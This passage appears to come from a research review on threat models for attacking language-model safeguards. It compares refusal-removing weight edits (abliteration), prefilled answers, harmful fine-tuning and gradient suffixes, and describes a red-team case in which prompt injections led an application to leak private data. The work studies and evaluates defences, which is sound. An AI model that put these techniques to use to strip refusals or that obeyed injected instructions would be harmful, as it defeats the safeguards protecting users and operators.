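After this change, none of these matrices can write anything in the direction $r$, and the model largely stops refusing. The recipe involves no training. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that it takes a single graphics card and can be done with a free tool called Heretic. Shi and colleagues cite a 2023 study that spent under $200 on fine-tuning to cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1%, and *Fool's Gold* (2026) mentions a newer method that needs only one prompt. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that removing refusals is this easy because refusal training leaves the dangerous abilities in the weights.

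Editing can also reduce refusals in large models. Shi and colleagues edited GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, and cut its refusals by 41 to 89 percentage points on seven sets of harmful requests. They detected no loss of ability. The redundancy argument is strong for someone with suitable hardware and many harmful requests.

It is much weaker for hosted copies. A customer of DeepSeek's API can write a prefill but can't edit the weights on DeepSeek's machines, and few people could run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves. Some hosts sell fine-tuning, though, and Shi and colleagues cite a study in which ten examples were enough to undo a hosted model's safety training. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) warns that such services would remain a risk even if developers stopped every jailbreak prompt. But it notes that moderation systems usually guard these services, and that most earlier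 tests involved guardrails that companies have since changed.

On the attacker's own machine, the cheaper method depends partly on the number of requests. If editing the model costs $F$ once and an input attack costs $c$ per request, editing is cheaper when the number of requests $n$ satisfies

$$n > \frac{F}{c}.$$

A gradient search that starts over for each request has a high $c$, so editing soon becomes more efficient. A short prefill that works unchanged on almost every request has a $c$ close to zero, so editing may never become more efficient. Reusable embedding vectors fall in between. Schwinn and colleagues (2024) fitted one set of vectors to 130 requests and tested it on 390 others. The vectors matched a fine-tuned model's 88.8% success rate after 30 rounds of training, while fine-tuning took 50 rounds and more memory. After 90 rounds, the vectors reached 93.6%. The study compared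 them with fine-tuning, though, and abliteration needs no rounds of training.

Editing can also take more skill than the recipe suggests. GLM-5.3-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. The usual tools look for weight matrices by name and miss the experts, because the software stores the experts' weights together in a different form. The tools then report a successful edit when almost nothing has changed. On Shi and colleagues' measure, editing only the parts these tools find lowered refusal by 0.066, while editing the experts as well lowered it by 0.776.

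A prefill needs no such adjustment, so an attacker can try one as soon as a new model is available. This advantage may not last, because once one person works out the edit and publishes the edited model, others can use it. FAR.AI used a publicly available edited model to write its prefills.

The evidence is mixed on which attacks best preserve a model's abilities. *Jailbreak-Tuning* holds that few jailbreak prompts leave a model's abilities intact and suggests that fine-tuning may do better. In FAR.AI's comparison, prefilled answers were usually better than the edited GPT-OSS model's but usually worse than the edited Qwen models'. Edits can also leave some refusals in place, as with GLM-5.3-Flash, which still refused some requests about violence, sex and hate after every edit that Shi and colleagues tried. Keyword searches can miss refusals and so overstate success. *Is Abliteration Getting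 Harder?* cites an informal comparison in which a keyword search found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts and a language-model judge found more than 33.

If the two routes were redundant, adding a prefill to an edited model should make little difference. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested this on ordinary Llama models and on versions with two defences against harmful fine-tuning. TAR rehearses such attacks during training so that refusals survive them, while SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. These are the success rates for the 3-billion-parameter model on one set of requests:

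| Version | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16% | 37% | 59% | 89% |
| SEAM | 3% | 20% | 41% | 80% |
| TAR | 6% | 3% | 22% | 13% |

The prefill made the edit much more successful on two versions and less successful on the third. On the 8-billion-parameter models, it added at most 2 points. The prefill was one fixed phrase of agreement, a style that FAR.AI found much weaker than others, so a better prefill might have added more.

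The abliteration figures favor the attacker because they count a request as broken if an edit worked at any layer and any of three strengths. By this measure, the attack broke 73% of requests on the 8-billion-parameter SEAM model. A single edit chosen at random succeeded 4% of the time, while one that Kuo and colleagues had selected using other requests succeeded 58% of the time. Much of the attack's success therefore depended on knowing which edit to make.

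A defence against fine-tuning can therefore fail against a different change to the weights, and adding a prefill sometimes strengthens the attack. Deleting the dangerous knowledge itself would weaken all of these attacks. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* tested methods for doing this, using harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills. No single method both removed the target ability in a way that survived later tampering and left other abilities intact.

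### Testing against the strongest attacker

Researchers who test with unrealistic attackers often defend this as preparation for the worst case. They rely partly on an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Nobody should rely on a chat template as the secret key, because open models come with theirs and an attacker may be able to work out a hidden one.

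But rejecting a prefill doesn't depend on secrecy. Anthropic says publicly that its newer models reject prefills, and callers who know this still can't use one. The rule about secrets therefore counts against hidden formats but not against access controls, as long as those controls cover every route to the model.

The other part of the argument is that strong attacks expose weaknesses that weaker ones miss. For example, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine image-classifier defences that a leading conference had just accepted and circumvented seven of them. Those seven had made gradients hard to use, which defeated the standard attacks without making the models much more robust.

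A defence can also fail when the attacker gains only a little freedom. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues examined a filter with a mathematical guarantee. The filter used a second model to check every substring of a message and blocked the message if any looked harmful. The guarantee assumed that the attacker would add a suffix but leave the harmful request intact. Schwinn and colleagues instead replaced the words that made one request look harmful with vague ones, then used gradients to find a suffix that steered the model back to the harmful subject. The filter found nothing harmful in the request or the suffix, and the model began to comply. They conclude that researchers should restrict the attacker as little as possible.

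However, the extra freedom in this example was realistic, since anyone with a text box can reword a request. The example is a better argument for dropping artificial restrictions on attackers than for assuming that every attacker controls the whole prompt.

Critics worry that such tests favour defences against attackers that nobody faces in practice. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) made an early version of this complaint about image classifiers. Well over fifty papers had assumed that the attacker is given an image and can change it only very slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would have to obey that rule and found no convincing case. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of changing it slightly.

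They object that those papers gave the attacker too little freedom, while the complaint about full prompt control is that it gives too much. Their proposed test applies to both cases. A researcher who studies a set of rules for security reasons should give at least one convincing example of an attacker who follows those rules. Full control of the prompt passes easily because anyone who runs an open model has it, but it doesn't describe a customer typing into a text box.

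Defending against the wrong attacker can also make a model worse at its ordinary work. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a classifier that resists tiny changes to a stop sign but recognises ordinary signs less well. StruQ and SecAlign, two defences for language models, similarly made a model worse at ordinary tasks. StruQ stopped nearly all hand-written injections but failed against gradient attacks. A company might reasonably accept the loss in performance if it expects only hand-written attacks, but it should not if it faces attackers who have a copy of its model.

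Strong attacks are still useful for checking weaker ones. Gilmer and colleagues warn of "hardness inversion", where a defence appears more robust against a more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. The more powerful attacker can always copy the weaker one, so this result usually means that the stronger attack failed to find inputs that would have worked.

A test can also be worth running without any real attacker in mind. A reader commenting on *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, a post about image classifiers, speculates that some researchers present a research problem as a practical threat because they think reviewers expect it. Researchers could easily say which of the two their paper is about.

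### What real attackers do

The title of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) became the slogan of this debate. In slides from February 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues report that they searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose software detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the software could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Most of these looked unlike anything in its training data. In a smaller group that the researchers studied by hand, the attackers had used decades-old tricks, such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

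This evidence is limited. The phishing pages came from one detector and predate ChatGPT. An incident database rarely shows how an attacker found a successful input, and someone who attacks a model at home leaves no record to search. The slides' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

The most relevant account for language models is *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft's in-house red team. The team found that simple methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. The paper gives two examples, neither of which required control of the full prompt. In the first, a model that usually refused harmful requests in text often complied when the team wrote the instructions on an image. In the second, the team wrote prompt injections in languages that are rare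 in training data to learn which internal functions an application had. They then planted another injection that made the model write a script calling those functions, and used the script to extract private data.

These testers are professionals employed by the company that makes the products, so criminals may choose differently. Bullwinkel and colleagues also observe that hand-written jailbreaks circulate on online forums far more widely than optimised suffixes, which is more direct evidence of what outsiders do. The decoy servers described earlier provide similar evidence, since one visitor tried an ordinary written jailbreak on a server that seemed to allow much more.

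Later papers often repeat the slogan without adding evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no real attacker is known to have used gradients, but reports no new search for such attackers.

A gradient attack can reveal a weakness that real attackers could find without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes this point about an attack based on GCG. An attacker could follow the same procedure but try random changes and keep the best one. In one test on SecAlign, random candidates did about as well as those the gradient suggested. The attacker would still need a way to score each attempt, such as a local copy of the model or token probabilities from the server.

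This evidence mainly concerns gradient-based attacks. It applies much less to prefills, which require no mathematics and which one person can post online for others to copy. The finding that attackers prefer simple methods makes prefills more worrying wherever a host accepts them.

### What an evaluation should report

Readers can judge whether a result applies to their own system if they know six things about the test. The study by Niloy and Rahaman shows how to fill them in, and why it helps to do so:

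| What to report | In Niloy and Rahaman's study |
|---|---|
| What the attacker knows | Not the weights or the system message |
| Which spans the attacker writes | The text prompt |
| In what form | Text |
| How many tries | One answer per prompt, although their attacker may keep trying |
| Which filters are active | None in the main test; four defences in a smaller one |
| Which deployment the test represents | A text-only API, tested on a local Ollama server |

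The mismatch in the fourth row means that an attacker who can try again would probably succeed more often than the main results suggest. According to the last row, the results apply to a server that accepts only text, not to an Ollama server that strangers can reach directly.

The entry for tries should include attempts made while developing an attack as well as those sent to the target. A suffix that needs only one message to the target may have taken 250,000 trials on a private copy to find. Researchers should also report the success rate for a single try alongside the rate for the best of many, and give the baseline the same number of tries.

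Queries and computing time don't fully measure what an attack requires. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Among 88 papers on attacks and defences at major security conferences, only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. FAR.AI's DeepSeek test, which listed the minutes each attack took, is a good example of better reporting.

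Studies should report settings that can change the result. *Fool's Gold* notes that studies of tampering with open models rarely say whether the model's reasoning was on, even though this affects success and the attacker can often control it. The choice of judge also matters. Niloy and Rahaman first used a list of refusal phrases, which made Llama-3.1-8B look far more vulnerable than Llama-3-8B (40.8% against 16.8%) because the list used straight apostrophes and missed refusals with curly ones. With a language model as judge, the rates were 18.4% and 17.2%. Even these rates are provisional, because they had not yet validated that judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

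Xu, Hu and colleagues want evaluations to measure whether an attack works consistently and transfers to other models, as well as its success rate. For a study of input control, the most useful addition would be a separate result for each level of access, with the request, model and judge held constant. A host that accepts messages but no prefills could then find the figure that applies to it. For a text-box result, the researcher should convert the finished attack to text and send it through the real tokenizer and template before counting it as a success.
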